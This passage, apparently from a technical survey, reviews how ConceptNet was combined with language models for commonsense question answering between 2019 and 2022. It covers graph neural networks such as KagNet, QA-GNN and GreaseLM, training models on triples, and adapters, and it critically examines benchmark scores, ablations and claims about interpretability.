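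Evidence from Liu and colleagues suggests a smaller effect. They wrote that ConceptNet has an "inherent advantage" on CommonsenseQA because the benchmark was built from it, and they compared it with their word-association network, which was not used to write the questions. ConceptNet raised the language model's score by 1.8 points and the association network raised it by 0.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Full use of the missing edge would have added about five points. The gain may have fallen short of that because their model also followed two-edge paths, which can connect the invented option to the question. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary-science questions written without either graph, the model scored 66.4% with the association network and 64.7% with ConceptNet, though scores varied by one to two points between runs.

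### Three scores for the same model

Papers report CommonsenseQA accuracy on three different sets of questions, often without much warning that the numbers differ. The official test has 1,140 questions with hidden answers, and the organisers score submitted predictions at most once every two weeks. The development set has 1,221 questions with public answers, so anyone can compute a score on it. Lin and colleagues made the in-house split because they needed to run many comparisons and could not wait two weeks for each. They randomly chose 1,241 of the 9,741 public training questions as a test set, trained on the other 8,500, and kept the official development set for tuning.

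The same language model, with no graph attached, gets quite different results:

| Score | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| development set, trained on 9,741 questions | 62.3% | 76.7% |
| development set, trained on 8,500 questions | 60.6% | 73.1% |
| official test | 56.7% | 72.1% |
| in-house test | 55.8% | 68.7% |

The BERT figures are from Lin and colleagues, the first RoBERTa figure is from Xu and colleagues, and the other RoBERTa figures are from the edge-counting study by Wang and colleagues. RoBERTa's scores span eight points, more than most of the gains that later papers credit to ConceptNet. If a graph-based system scores 74% on the in-house test, it is about five points better than RoBERTa-large alone, but if the 74% is a development score from the full training set, it is nearly three points worse.

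Development scores are high partly because researchers train several versions of a model, keep the one that does best on the development set, and report its score on those same questions, which partly reflects luck. Choosing among a few runs would normally add a point or so, but the gaps in the table are four to eight points, so the development questions may also be easier than the others. In-house test scores are the lowest, and the smaller training set is one likely cause. Scores are also harder to compare because Xu and colleagues report the best of three runs, while Wang and colleagues report the average over repeated runs.

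Even scores on the same test need careful comparison. With 1,140 questions, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about ±2.5 points. Some papers widened that margin by making their own splits. *Coarse-to-Careful* (2021), for example, randomly divided the development set into 60% for tuning and 40% for testing, which left fewer than 500 test questions. Because the official leaderboard did not accept systems that use ConceptNet, their developers came to depend on the in-house split, where the missing edge is just as visible and the scores have no footnote.

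## Graph neural networks alongside a language model (2019 to 2022)

From 2019 to 2022, most systems that added ConceptNet to a language model had the same basic design. For each answer option, the system found the ConceptNet concepts mentioned in the question and the option, then retrieved the paths connecting them, which formed a subgraph. The language model turned the text of the question and option into one vector, a graph neural network turned the subgraph into another, and a small network combined the two into a score. The system picked the option with the highest score.

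For a question about where a child sits at a desk, the subgraph for the right answer, "schoolroom", contains the path child → AtLocation → classroom → Synonym → schoolroom. The new systems could follow a chain like this, whereas TriAN had kept only the relation type of each edge and the Knowledgeable Reader had looked up single triples. Their developers claimed that, compared with a language model alone, the new systems would be better at structured reasoning, such as handling the word "not", and would let a person see the path behind an answer.

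### Message passing

A graph neural network holds a vector for every node and updates the vectors in rounds. In each round, every node receives messages from its neighbours and changes its own vector accordingly. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier networks fit this scheme, and used it to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. They wrote it as three steps:

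mᵢ = Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

hᵢ′ = U(hᵢ, mᵢ)

y = R(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

Here hᵢ is the vector of node i, j runs over its neighbours, and eᵢⱼ describes the edge between the two. M computes the message from one neighbour, and mᵢ is the sum of all the messages to node i. U combines mᵢ with hᵢ to give the node's new vector, hᵢ′. After the last round, R turns all the node vectors into a single output y, which must not depend on the order in which the program lists the nodes. Training sets the weights inside M, U and R.

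In the graph of Anna's milk, four nodes form a chain from "milk" to "fridge" to "refrigerator" to "keeping food from spoiling". Suppose each node holds a single number. In every round, it sends that number to its neighbours as its message, then moves its own number halfway towards the average of the messages it receives. "Milk" starts at 1 and the others at 0. "Fridge" rises to 0.25 in the first round, "refrigerator" to 0.06 in the second, and "keeping food from spoiling" to 0.03 in the third. Each round carries information across one edge, so a network needs three rounds to connect nodes three edges apart, and the signal weakens along the way.

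This fixed rule resembles retrofitting, which also pulls the vectors of linked words together. But a graph neural network learns from the task how to compute its messages, and it runs separately on the subgraph for each question and answer option.

The rule in the example also ignores the names of the relations. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave each relation its own weights, in a method called relational graph convolution, or R-GCN:

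hᵢ′ = σ( Σᵣ Σⱼ (1/cᵢᵣ) Wᵣ hⱼ + W₀ hᵢ )

Wᵣ is the weight matrix for relation r and turns a neighbour's vector into a message, so a neighbour on an AtLocation edge sends a different message from one on an Antonym edge. The inner sum runs over node i's neighbours under relation r, and cᵢᵣ is usually the number of those neighbours, which makes the sum an average. W₀ transforms the node's own vector, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

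The drawback is that the matrices hold many weights: 340,000 for each round, with 34 relation types and vectors of 100 numbers. CommonsenseQA's in-house split has only 8,500 training questions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warned that such a network easily overfits, especially for rare relations, memorising its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. They reduced the risk by building all the matrices from a few shared ones.

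R-GCN also gives equal weight to all of a node's neighbours under the same relation. *Graph Attention Networks* (2017) introduced a network that computes a separate weight for each neighbour, so useful neighbours can count for more. QA-GNN and GreaseLM, two of the most successful systems of the period, build on this design.

### KagNet and MHGRN

KagNet, which Lin and colleagues presented in 2019, set the pattern for later systems. It begins by matching the words of the question and the answer option to ConceptNet's nodes. For "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?", plain matching finds "sitting", "close", "watch tv", "watch", "tv", "sort" and "pain". "Sort" is irrelevant here, and "close" could also mean to shut. The program drops very common words and matches words by their root forms, but it leaves most of this noise for later steps to handle.

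Next, the program searches for paths of up to three edges from each question concept to each option concept. These paths, plus any direct edges among the question concepts or among the option concepts, form what Lin and colleagues call the schema graph. Before the search, they merged ConceptNet's 42 relation types into 17 to make connections more frequent.

The program then prunes the paths. It rates how plausible each triple is, using concept and relation vectors trained earlier on the graph itself. A path's score is the product of its triples' scores. The program deletes paths that score below 0.15, unless fewer than three paths connect the two concepts. For example, a path of three triples that score 0.5 each has a score of 0.125, so the program would normally delete it. Pruning removes about a third of the paths.

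The network itself has three parts:

1. Two rounds of graph convolution, which work like R-GCN but with the same weights for every relation, adjust each concept's vector to its neighbours. Lin and colleagues expected this to help separate the senses of a word like "close".
2. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads each path triple by triple and condenses it into one vector. The relation names enter the calculation only here.
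3. Attention assigns a weight to every path between two concepts, and then a weight to every pair of concepts. The text of the question influences both sets of weights. The weighted average is the vector for the whole graph, from which a final network computes a score between 0 and 1.

KagNet raised BERT-large from 55.8% to 57.2% on the in-house test and from 56.7% to 58.9% on the official one. Without pruning, accuracy on the in-house test fell to 55.3%, and without either level of attention it fell to about 56.1%. When Lin and colleagues replaced the whole network with an R-GCN, it fell to 55.1%, below BERT-large without a graph. They also tested the trained system, without further training, on SWAG, the questions about what happens next in a scene. It answered 59.0% correctly, against 56.5% for BERT-large trained on the same CommonsenseQA questions.

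The gain almost vanished with a better language model. KagNet on top of RoBERTa scored 77.56% on the official development set, against 77.47% for RoBERTa alone, a difference of one correct answer out of 1,221. Lin and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa had reached the dataset's limit. They also reported that KagNet often chose the opposite of the right answer when a question contained a negation, because the matching step ignores words like "not".

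KagNet also takes a lot of computation, because it processes every path separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) solved this in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* with the multi-hop graph relation network (MHGRN). In a single round, MHGRN sends messages along whole paths of several edges, and each message depends on the order of the relations along its path. The network weights each sequence of relations based on the question's text and the relations themselves, so it can learn to discount an illogical sequence such as AtLocation followed by CapableOf. Dynamic programming, which reuses the results for short paths when computing longer ones, keeps the amount of computation proportional to the path length. Accuracy rose with paths of up to three edges and then fell, probably because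 longer paths add noise. MHGRN raised the accuracy of BERT-large by 5.2 points on the in-house test and that of RoBERTa-large by 2.4.

### QA-GNN: the question as a node

In KagNet and MHGRN, the text of the question affects the graph calculation, but the graph doesn't change the vector that represents the text. QA-GNN, a 2021 system by Yasunaga and colleagues at Stanford, adds the text to the graph as a node that represents the question and option together. It connects this node to every concept mentioned in either, using two new relation types to mark whether the concept comes from the question or the option. The node starts with RoBERTa's vector for the text and exchanges messages with the concepts in every round.

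The other nodes start with vectors that Feng and colleagues had computed with BERT-large. They used a template to turn each ConceptNet triple into a sentence, ran the sentences through the model, and averaged each concept's vectors across all its occurrences. Even the graph side of these systems therefore includes some of what BERT learned from text.

QA-GNN retrieves all concepts on paths of up to two edges between the mentioned concepts, and many of them are irrelevant to the question. Yasunaga and colleagues give "holiday" and "river bank" as off-topic examples from one subgraph, and "human" and "place" as examples too general to help. To filter the concepts, QA-GNN appends each one's name to the text of the question and option, and scores its relevance by the probability the language model gives the name in that context. It keeps the 200 nodes with the highest scores and also uses their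 scores to calculate attention.

The network then runs five rounds of message passing. The formulas below follow one message from a sending node s to a receiving node t. The vectors hₛ and hₜ are the current vectors of the two nodes, with D = 200 numbers each. The vectors uₛ and uₜ encode what type each node is: the question node, a concept from the question, a concept from the option, or any other concept. The vectors ρₛ and ρₜ encode the relevance scores, and eₛₜ encodes the relation on the edge as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that relation's position. Each f is a small network or matrix with its own weights. The first two formulas compute the message:

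rₛₜ = f₁(eₛₜ, uₛ, uₜ)

mₛₜ = f₂(hₛ, uₛ, rₛₜ)

The vector rₛₜ describes the edge, including the types of the nodes at its two ends, and mₛₜ is the message. The message therefore combines the content of the sending node with the meaning of the edge. Four more formulas give its weight:

qₛ = f₃(hₛ, uₛ, ρₛ)

kₜ = f₄(hₜ, uₜ, ρₜ, rₛₜ)

γₛₜ = (qₛ · kₜ) / √D

αₛₜ = exp(γₛₜ) / Σₓ exp(γₛₓ)

The query vector qₛ summarises the sender, and the key vector kₜ summarises the receiver and the edge. The dot in the third formula means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, so γₛₜ is large when they point in similar directions. Dividing by √D keeps γₛₜ from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. The last formula turns these values into attention weights. In it, x runs over all nodes that receive a message from s, including s itself, so the weights of a sender's messages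 add up to 1. If a node sent only two messages, with γ values of 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12.

Finally, the receiving node adds up its weighted messages:

hₜ′ = f₅( Σₛ αₛₜ mₛₜ ) + hₜ

Here s ranges over t and its neighbours. Adding the old vector hₜ at the end preserves the node's existing information, so each round only has to compute a change to that vector.

After five rounds, the program scores option a for question q:

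p(a | q) ∝ exp( f₆(z, z′, g) )

The vector z is RoBERTa's original vector for the text, z′ is the question node's vector after the last round, and g is a summary of all the concept nodes. The sign ∝ means that the program divides each option's result by the total for all options, so the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts RoBERTa and the graph network together to raise the probability of the right option. It took about 20 hours on two graphics cards.

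Yasunaga and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. On the in-house development set, the full system scored 76.5%. It scored 74.8% without the edges between the question node and the concepts, and 75.6% without the relevance scores. On test questions that mention more than ten concepts, and so have large subgraphs, the relevance scores added 2.0 points, compared with 0.6 points on the rest.

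The score was also 75.6% without the relation names, and including them added less than one point. Yet the names distinguish a graph of facts from a list of related words. Without them, the graph links milk to a fridge but doesn't show whether the fridge is where milk is kept or something made of milk.

### GreaseLM: exchange at several layers

QA-GNN condenses the text into a single vector before the graph network starts, so the graph can't influence how the language model processes the individual words. *GreaseLM* (Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) lets the language model and the graph network influence each other at several stages.

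A language model like RoBERTa processes text in layers. Each layer updates the vector of every token (a word or part of a word) by attention to the other tokens. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers, and GreaseLM leaves the first 19 unchanged. It adds a special token to the text and a special node to the graph, and connects this node to the concepts that the question and option mention. In each of the last five layers, the following happens:

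1. The language model's layer updates the vectors of all tokens.
2. The graph network runs one round of message passing among the nodes.
3. A small network takes the vectors of the special token and the special node, mixes them, and returns a new vector to each.

In the next layer, the other tokens attend to the special token, and the concepts receive messages from the special node. Information from the graph thus reaches every word, and information from the text reaches every concept, but only through these two vectors.

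On the in-house development set, GreaseLM scored 78.5%. Without the mixing step it scored 76.5%, the same as QA-GNN, and with mixing at only every other layer it scored 76.3%.

One test changed the concepts' initial vectors. With random vectors instead of those from BERT, accuracy fell to 60.8%, far below the 73.1% that RoBERTa-large reaches on the same questions without a graph, so the combined system evidently had not learned to ignore a useless graph. With vectors that a standard method had learned from the triples, accuracy was 77.7%, so the BERT vectors helped but were not essential.

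### The scores

Every system in the table uses RoBERTa-large. The results are averages over repeated runs, with standard deviations where the papers give them. The systems in the last column use AristoRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa-large that also receives relevant science facts as text.

| System | CommonsenseQA, in-house test | OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA with science facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| no graph | 68.7% (±0.6) | 64.8% (±2.4) | 78.4% (±1.6) |
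| R-GCN | 68.4% (±0.7) | 62.5% (±1.6) | 74.6% (±2.5) |
| KagNet | 69.0% (±0.8) | not given | not given |
| MHGRN | 71.1% (±0.8) | 66.9% (±1.2) | 80.6% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% (±0.9) | 67.8% (±2.8) | 82.8% (±1.6) |
| GreaseLM | 74.2% (±0.4) | not given | 84.8% |
| CORN | 74.4% (±0.6) | 71.3% (±0.6) | not given |
| ACENet | 74.7% (±0.7) | 70.5% (±0.1) | 83.4% (±0.1) |

*CORN* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2022) connects every layer of a small text network to a layer of the graph network. *ACENet* (Hao, Xie and Zhang, 2022) lets the subgraphs of the competing options exchange information, so the network can compare options instead of scoring each one on its own.

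On CommonsenseQA, R-GCN and KagNet did no better than RoBERTa-large alone, within the spread between runs. The gains of MHGRN (2.4 points) and QA-GNN (4.7 points) are several times larger than that spread, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. QA-GNN also scored 76.1% on the official test, against 72.1% for RoBERTa alone. Progress nearly stopped after QA-GNN. The three systems from 2022 scored within half a point of one another, and GreaseLM's lead over QA-GNN is about as large as the spread between runs.

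These systems levelled off close to 74.5%, the estimated score of a RoBERTa-large that merely rules out the option without a ConceptNet edge. The agreement could be a coincidence, but an experiment with CORN also suggests that the systems benefited mainly from direct edges. Guan and colleagues compared several ways to build the subgraph. On CommonsenseQA, the design's main benchmark, the best was to use only direct edges between the question's concepts and the option's, which gave 74.4%. Adding neighbouring concepts lowered the score to 72.7%, and adding the concepts on connecting paths lowered it to about 71.7%, so the longer chains of facts that motivated the design reduced accuracy. They attributed this to the way the benchmark was built.

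OpenBookQA is a cleaner test because its questions do not come from ConceptNet. CORN did best with neighbouring concepts, scoring 71.3% against 69.3% with direct edges only. The results are noisier, since the test set has only 500 questions. QA-GNN's gain of 3.0 points over plain RoBERTa-large could be chance, because it is about as large as the spread between runs. CORN and ACENet each gained about six points, which is too much to be chance. When the text included science facts, QA-GNN added 4.4 points and GreaseLM 6.4. The way CommonsenseQA was written cannot explain these gains, so they are the best evidence from this period that ConceptNet helped. The choice of network still mattered a great deal, since R-GCN lost 2 to 4 points on the same questions with the same graph.

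The benefit was smaller in medicine. On practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, a specialised language model scored 37.2% alone. With a graph made from medical databases, it scored 38.0% using QA-GNN and 38.5% using GreaseLM. Guessing would score 25%.

Zhang and colleagues also stressed GreaseLM's efficiency. With about 359 million weights, it beat T5, a language model with 3 billion weights, which scored 83.2% on OpenBookQA. UnifiedQA, which has 11 billion weights and no graph, beat both with 87.2%.

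### Negation and structured reasoning

Yasunaga and colleagues argued that the graph acts as a scaffold for reasoning about the things that a question mentions. Their main evidence is a subset of the in-house test, the questions that contain words such as "no", "not" or "unlikely":

| System | All questions | Questions with negation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 68.7% | 54.2% |
| KagNet | 69.0% | 54.2% |
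| MHGRN | 71.1% | 54.8% |
| QA-GNN without edges to the question node | 71.5% | 55.1% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 58.8% |

QA-GNN gained 4.6 points on questions with negation, while the earlier graph systems gained almost nothing. Removing the edges to the question node eliminates most of QA-GNN's gain, which supports the argument that text and graph need to interact.

But QA-GNN gained 4.7 points across all questions, so it did not improve more on negation than on anything else. Its accuracy on questions with negation was still about 14.5 points below its average, the same gap as for RoBERTa alone. A uniform gain like this could come from a clue unrelated to negation. The subset is also small. Hao and colleagues counted 114 such questions among the 1,221 in the development set, and if the test set has a similar share, the 4.6-point gain on negation amounts to about five questions. GreaseLM's lead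 on negation was also only five questions. It scored 69.9% on 83 development questions, against 63.8% for RoBERTa-large. Its lead was larger on 167 questions with hedging words such as "sometimes" or "maybe", at 78.4% to 70.7%.

Yasunaga and colleagues also edited questions to see whether the answers changed as they should. One question asks what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair. QA-GNN correctly chose "art supply", and when the researchers deleted "not", it switched to "hair brush". RoBERTa chose "hair brush" both times. Across seven versions of two questions, QA-GNN answered six correctly and RoBERTa four. QA-GNN's one error was on a double negative, about what you may not become if you read a book that is not dry. These examples illustrate the behaviour the researchers hoped for, but two questions are too few to show that QA-GNN behaves this way in general.

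A separate pilot study used logical queries instead of ordinary sentences, such as a query for the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. QA-GNN ranked a correct answer among its top three for 40% of the queries, compared with 15% for a language model without a graph network. Graph networks are evidently good at queries that already have a logical form, but the study did not test the separate problem of turning everyday questions into that form.

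### Readable explanations

The second claim was that people can see why these systems chose an answer, because anyone can read a path through ConceptNet.

Each system's explanations come from its attention weights. For KagNet, a person looks up the pair of concepts with the largest weight and the top-ranked path between them. MHGRN can compute its highest-scoring path directly, and for the question about the child at the desk, a path through "classroom" is a plausible explanation. For QA-GNN, Yasunaga and colleagues traced the strongest weights outward from the question node. In one case, the weights led to "elevator" and "basement", from both to "building", and then to the right answer, "office building". In another, "sea" and "ocean" linked "crab" to "salt water", though the question may not mention either. Zhang and colleagues followed the weights through GreaseLM's layers on a question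 containing the word "unlikely". The weight on "bug" rose and then fell, while in QA-GNN, which got the question wrong, it kept rising.

All of this evidence consists of selected examples, and an explanation can be plausible without having caused the answer. An attention weight measures how much of one vector went into another, but it doesn't show whether the answer would have been different without it. In QA-GNN, the final network also receives RoBERTa's vector for the text directly, so it can reach an answer from the text alone while the graph still yields a sensible path. The relation names make such a path readable, yet removing them lowered QA-GNN's score by less than a point. Hao and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that methods of this kind are "usually not interpretable enough". To find out whether a path caused an answer, researchers have to change the graph and check whether the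 answer changes too.

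## Training language models on ConceptNet's facts (2019 to 2021)

A graph network has to consult ConceptNet for every question. Other researchers used the graph only once, in advance, by training a language model further on text or practice questions made from ConceptNet's triples. The finished model runs like any other language model, without matching concepts or searching for paths. But its new facts are implicit, so nobody can look them up or correct them.

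The simplest way to train a language model on ConceptNet is to write each triple as a short sentence and apply masked-word training, the method originally used to train BERT. It hides about 15% of the words and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts them well. For example, the fact (book, AtLocation, library) becomes "book at location library", with a word such as "library" hidden. Oltramari, Francis and colleagues (2022) report in *Generalizable Neuro-symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering* that this gave BERT little gain on CommonsenseQA.

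### Align, Mask and Select

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Align, Mask and Select*, replaced the bare triples with real sentences and made each sentence into a multiple-choice question. They removed triples with non-English words or long phrases, and all those with the relations RelatedTo and IsA, which left 606,564. For each triple, their program takes three steps:

1. Align: it searches English Wikipedia for sentences that contain both concepts. For (population, AtLocation, city), one match begins "The largest city by population is Birmingham".
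2. Mask: it replaces one of the concepts, here "city", with a placeholder. The sentence becomes the question, and "city" is the right answer.
3. Select: it picks four wrong answers that ConceptNet links to the other concept by the same relation. For "population" they are Michigan, Petrie dish, country and "area with people inhabiting".

This produced 16.3 million questions. BERT-large trained on them for one pass, which took about three days on 16 graphics cards, and then trained on CommonsenseQA's own questions. The sentences fit the triples only loosely. The one about Birmingham doesn't state that cities have populations, and it ends by calling Birmingham the most industrialized city, so a model can copy the answer, "city", from the text.

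On the official CommonsenseQA test, the extra training raised BERT-large from 56.7% to 62.2%, or 63 more correct answers out of 1,140, and the smaller BERT-base from 53.0% to 56.2%. But the benchmark favours this method, because Ye and colleagues filtered the triples and chose the wrong answers much as Talmor and colleagues had done for CommonsenseQA. They acknowledge that their questions could count as additional training data for the benchmark. The model may also have learned which concepts ConceptNet links, and therefore which answer option has no link. Ruling out that option alone would raise BERT-large to roughly 63%, about the score it reached with the extra training. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation or try training on random facts, a control that other researchers used later.

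Their result on the Winograd Schema Challenge is more informative, because the challenge's pronoun puzzles do not come from ConceptNet. The extra training raised BERT-large's accuracy from 71.4% to 75.5%, which is only 11 more correct answers out of 273. In one pair of puzzles, Dan has to stop Bill from toying with an injured bird, and "he" is either very compassionate or very cruel. BERT-large chose Bill both times, while the retrained model answered both correctly. The whole gain came from puzzles in which the right name is the one farther from the pronoun, where accuracy rose from 60.6% to 68.6%. When the right name was the closer one, both models scored 82.4%. The extra training may therefore have weakened a tendency to choose the nearest name without adding much knowledge.

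Ye and colleagues also compared several kinds of extra training for BERT-base:

| Extra training | CommonsenseQA, development set |
|---|---|
| none | 58.2% |
| masked-word training on the Wikipedia sentences | 58.8% |
| questions made from bare triples | 59.1% |
| Wikipedia questions with random wrong answers | 59.4% |
| Wikipedia questions plus masked-word training | 59.9% |
| Wikipedia questions with related wrong answers | 60.8% |

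With 1,221 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the order of the middle rows could be due to chance. The results are clearer on GLUE, a collection of general language tests of skills such as grammar, sentiment and paraphrase. Training on bare triples lowered BERT-base's scores on all eight GLUE tasks that Ye and colleagues ran, while training on the Wikipedia questions left BERT-large's scores almost unchanged.

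### Adapters

Ordinary further training changes all of a model's weights, so a large amount of new material can damage what the model learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Adapters are small added layers that avoid the problem by holding the new knowledge themselves. Lauscher, Majewska and colleagues (2020), in *Common Sense or World Knowledge?*, inserted two adapters into each of BERT-base's 12 layers and trained only the adapters on ConceptNet material. For each token's vector x, an adapter computes:

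x′ = x + W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x has 768 numbers. The matrix W₁ compresses it to 64 numbers, f is a simple non-linear function, and W₂ expands the result back to 768. The adapter adds this result to x, so it can only adjust BERT's own vector. The 24 adapters have about 2.4 million weights in total, roughly 2% as many as BERT-base.

Lauscher and colleagues trained one set of adapters on the original Open Mind sentences and another on text made from ConceptNet. A program made this text by following random paths through the graph and writing each edge as a sentence, for a total of 34.6 million sentences. One passage begins "alcoholism causes stigma. stigma is used in the context of christianity", followed by a statement that Christianity is part of religion. The training items were passages like this with some words hidden, such as "stigma".

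GLUE includes a diagnostic set in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, with each item labeled by the kind of knowledge it needs. The table gives GLUE's average score and results for three of these kinds of knowledge, scored from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers. The step counts show how long the adapters trained.

| Test | BERT-base | Open Mind, 25,000 steps | Open Mind, 100,000 steps | ConceptNet, 50,000 steps | ConceptNet, 100,000 steps |
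|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 75.1 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| named entities | 15.1 | 31.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| world knowledge | 10.3 | 25.3 | 17.3 | 21.1 | 25.6 |
| common sense | 29.0 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 24.4 |

The average score hardly changed. All four versions gained between 7 and 21 points on named entities and world knowledge, but all four scored lower on common sense, which volunteers had built ConceptNet to cover. Lauscher and colleagues read the test items and found that the test uses these labels differently from ConceptNet's makers. An item on world knowledge asks whether a meeting in Stockholm was a meeting in Sweden, and ConceptNet has the edge (Stockholm, PartOf, Sweden). An item on common sense asks whether a man who "deceitfully proclaimed" that he had all he ever wanted was satisfied. No triple answers that, because the answer depends on how "deceitfully"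 changes the meaning.

These results include no measure of variation between runs, and some are unstable. On RTE, one of GLUE's inference tasks, the ConceptNet adapters scored 69.7% after 50,000 steps and 64.1% after 100,000, compared with 66.4% for BERT alone. The gains on named entities and world knowledge are more credible because they appear in every version.

### Practice questions from several graphs

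Ye and colleagues still trained their model on each benchmark's own questions before testing it. In *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020) trained a model only on questions made from knowledge graphs, then tested it on five benchmarks without training it on their questions. Researchers call this zero-shot testing.

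One set of 157,000 questions came from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata, a graph of facts about people, places and things, with some wrong answers from Visual Genome, a graph of objects in photographs. Another 535,000 came from ATOMIC, a graph of everyday events with their likely causes and effects. The program writes a triple as a sentence, removes the last concept and uses it as the right answer. It draws two wrong answers at random from other triples with the same relation. For example:

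- "Losing weight is for": being healthier (right), embedded software, buying things in store.
- "Robin takes the fifth. As a result, Robin wanted to": withhold information (right), go to the cinema, hear what they think.

To score an option, the model puts it into the sentence, hides one word at a time and averages the log-probabilities of the hidden words. Training then minimises this ranking loss:

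L = (1/m) Σᵢ max(0, η − S_y + Sᵢ)

S_y is the score of the right answer, the sum runs over the wrong answers, m is the number of options, and η is the margin by which the right answer's score should exceed each wrong answer's. If the margin is 1, the right answer scores −2, and the wrong ones score −2.4 and −4, the first wrong answer is within the margin and contributes 0.6, while the second contributes nothing. Dividing by the three options gives a loss of 0.2. Training pushes the scores apart until the right answer leads by the full margin.

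The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-large on the development sets. The column "concept graphs" stands for the questions from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata.

| Benchmark | No extra training | Concept graphs | ATOMIC | Both | Trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 45.0% | 67.9% | 64.2% | 67.4% | 78.5% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 47.3% | 54.8% | 63.1% | 63.2% | 76.6% |
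| aNLI (explaining how a story ended) | 65.5% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 70.5% | 85.6% |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 67.6% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 57.5% | 59.4% | 59.6% | 60.9% | 79.3% |

RoBERTa-large improved on every benchmark, though by only two to three and a half points on WinoGrande. On SocialIQA it scored 13 points higher than a system built on COMET, a language model trained to write new triples. The older GPT-2 gained less, and its PIQA score fell from 68.9% to at best 68.6% after the training.

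The concept graphs helped more than ATOMIC on CommonsenseQA, and ATOMIC helped more on SocialIQA, so each benchmark gained more from the graph that people had used to write it. Yet the ATOMIC questions alone gave more than four-fifths of the best gain on CommonsenseQA. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something the two sets of questions share, either general everyday knowledge or practice at choosing a sensible ending.

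Ma and colleagues separated the effect of the facts from that of the question format by training RoBERTa-large to predict masked words in the same questions, rewritten as plain sentences with their correct answers. With the concept graphs, this raised the CommonsenseQA score to 57.3%, about half of the gain from the ranking method. With ATOMIC, the score fell slightly to 43.8%, and scores also fell on aNLI, PIQA and WinoGrande. The plain sentences contained the same facts as the questions, so ATOMIC's gain on CommonsenseQA under the ranking method depended on the question format.

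The questions were often poor. When Ma and colleagues had five researchers answer a sample of 100, they got 78.0% right for ATOMIC and 80.7% for the concept graphs. In one question about what a person can do, all three options are valid, including "check snow level", but the program treated two as wrong only because the graph had no such edge. Keeping only the hardest questions made matters worse because it favoured unfair ones. With ATOMIC, it cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 64.2% to 46.4%.

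### Why training on triples may teach little

Template sentences are short, often ungrammatical and without context, unlike the text that a language model learned from. Training on them therefore teaches a model to produce odd sentences along with the facts. This is consistent with the drop in BERT-base's GLUE scores after training on bare triples. Better sentences help somewhat. Oltramari and colleagues trained a BERT-based system on 930,000 sentences from Open Mind volunteers and raised its CommonsenseQA development score from 64.1% to 65.2%.

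Triples also omit details needed to answer some questions. Oltramari and colleagues give a PIQA question that asks whether to wear a shawl by placing it on your shoulders or under them. The fact (shawl, AtLocation, shoulders) fits both options. No training method can recover the difference from this triple, because AtLocation does not distinguish "on" from "under".

Another reason is that RoBERTa-large already had some of the knowledge that the triples were supposed to supply. It scored 45.0% on CommonsenseQA, more than twice the rate of guessing, with no graph and no training on the dataset. Training on a fact that the model can already predict changes little. Models also fail to integrate some other facts. *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* (2022) introduced a way to estimate which facts a model had integrated during such training, and applied it to ERNIE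 and K-Adapter, two models with added facts. Dropping the facts that a model had not integrated left its performance unchanged, and the models did better on test items that involved the integrated facts.

Training a model on new knowledge can also weaken its existing skills. When Oltramari and colleagues trained their system on ATOMIC, its CommonsenseQA score fell from 64.1% to 61.2%. It got worse on most types of question but better on those about desires, which resemble ATOMIC's relations. They concluded that the training shifts the weights towards the graph's subject matter, which hurts performance when a test covers something else. Newly added knowledge can likewise displace knowledge added earlier, according to *K-Adapter* (2020), which trains a separate adapter for each kind of knowledge to prevent this. Yet Lauscher and colleagues' ConceptNet adapters lowered BERT's score on GLUE's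 grammar test from 52.1 to 48.8, even though they left the original weights unchanged.

Irrelevant facts and ambiguous words add to the problem. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Commonsense Knowledge Graph in Pretrained Models for Social Commonsense Tasks*, looked up the triples for the words in SocialIQA's questions and turned them into sentences such as "barbecue is a word used in the context of cooking". Training RoBERTa on these sentences lowered its accuracy from 78.0% to 76.8%. They attributed the drop to triples that were irrelevant to the question, partly because ConceptNet does not separate a word's senses. In one case, the graph connected "barbecue" to "attend" through "dish" and "serve".

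### Gains when training data is scarce

Supporters of this approach can reply that these failures mostly occur when a model already has thousands of training questions for the task, and that a graph helps most when the model has few or none. The zero-shot results of Ma and colleagues fit this view. Training on their questions added 22.9 points on CommonsenseQA for a model that had trained on no other questions, far more than any graph added to a model that had trained on the benchmark.

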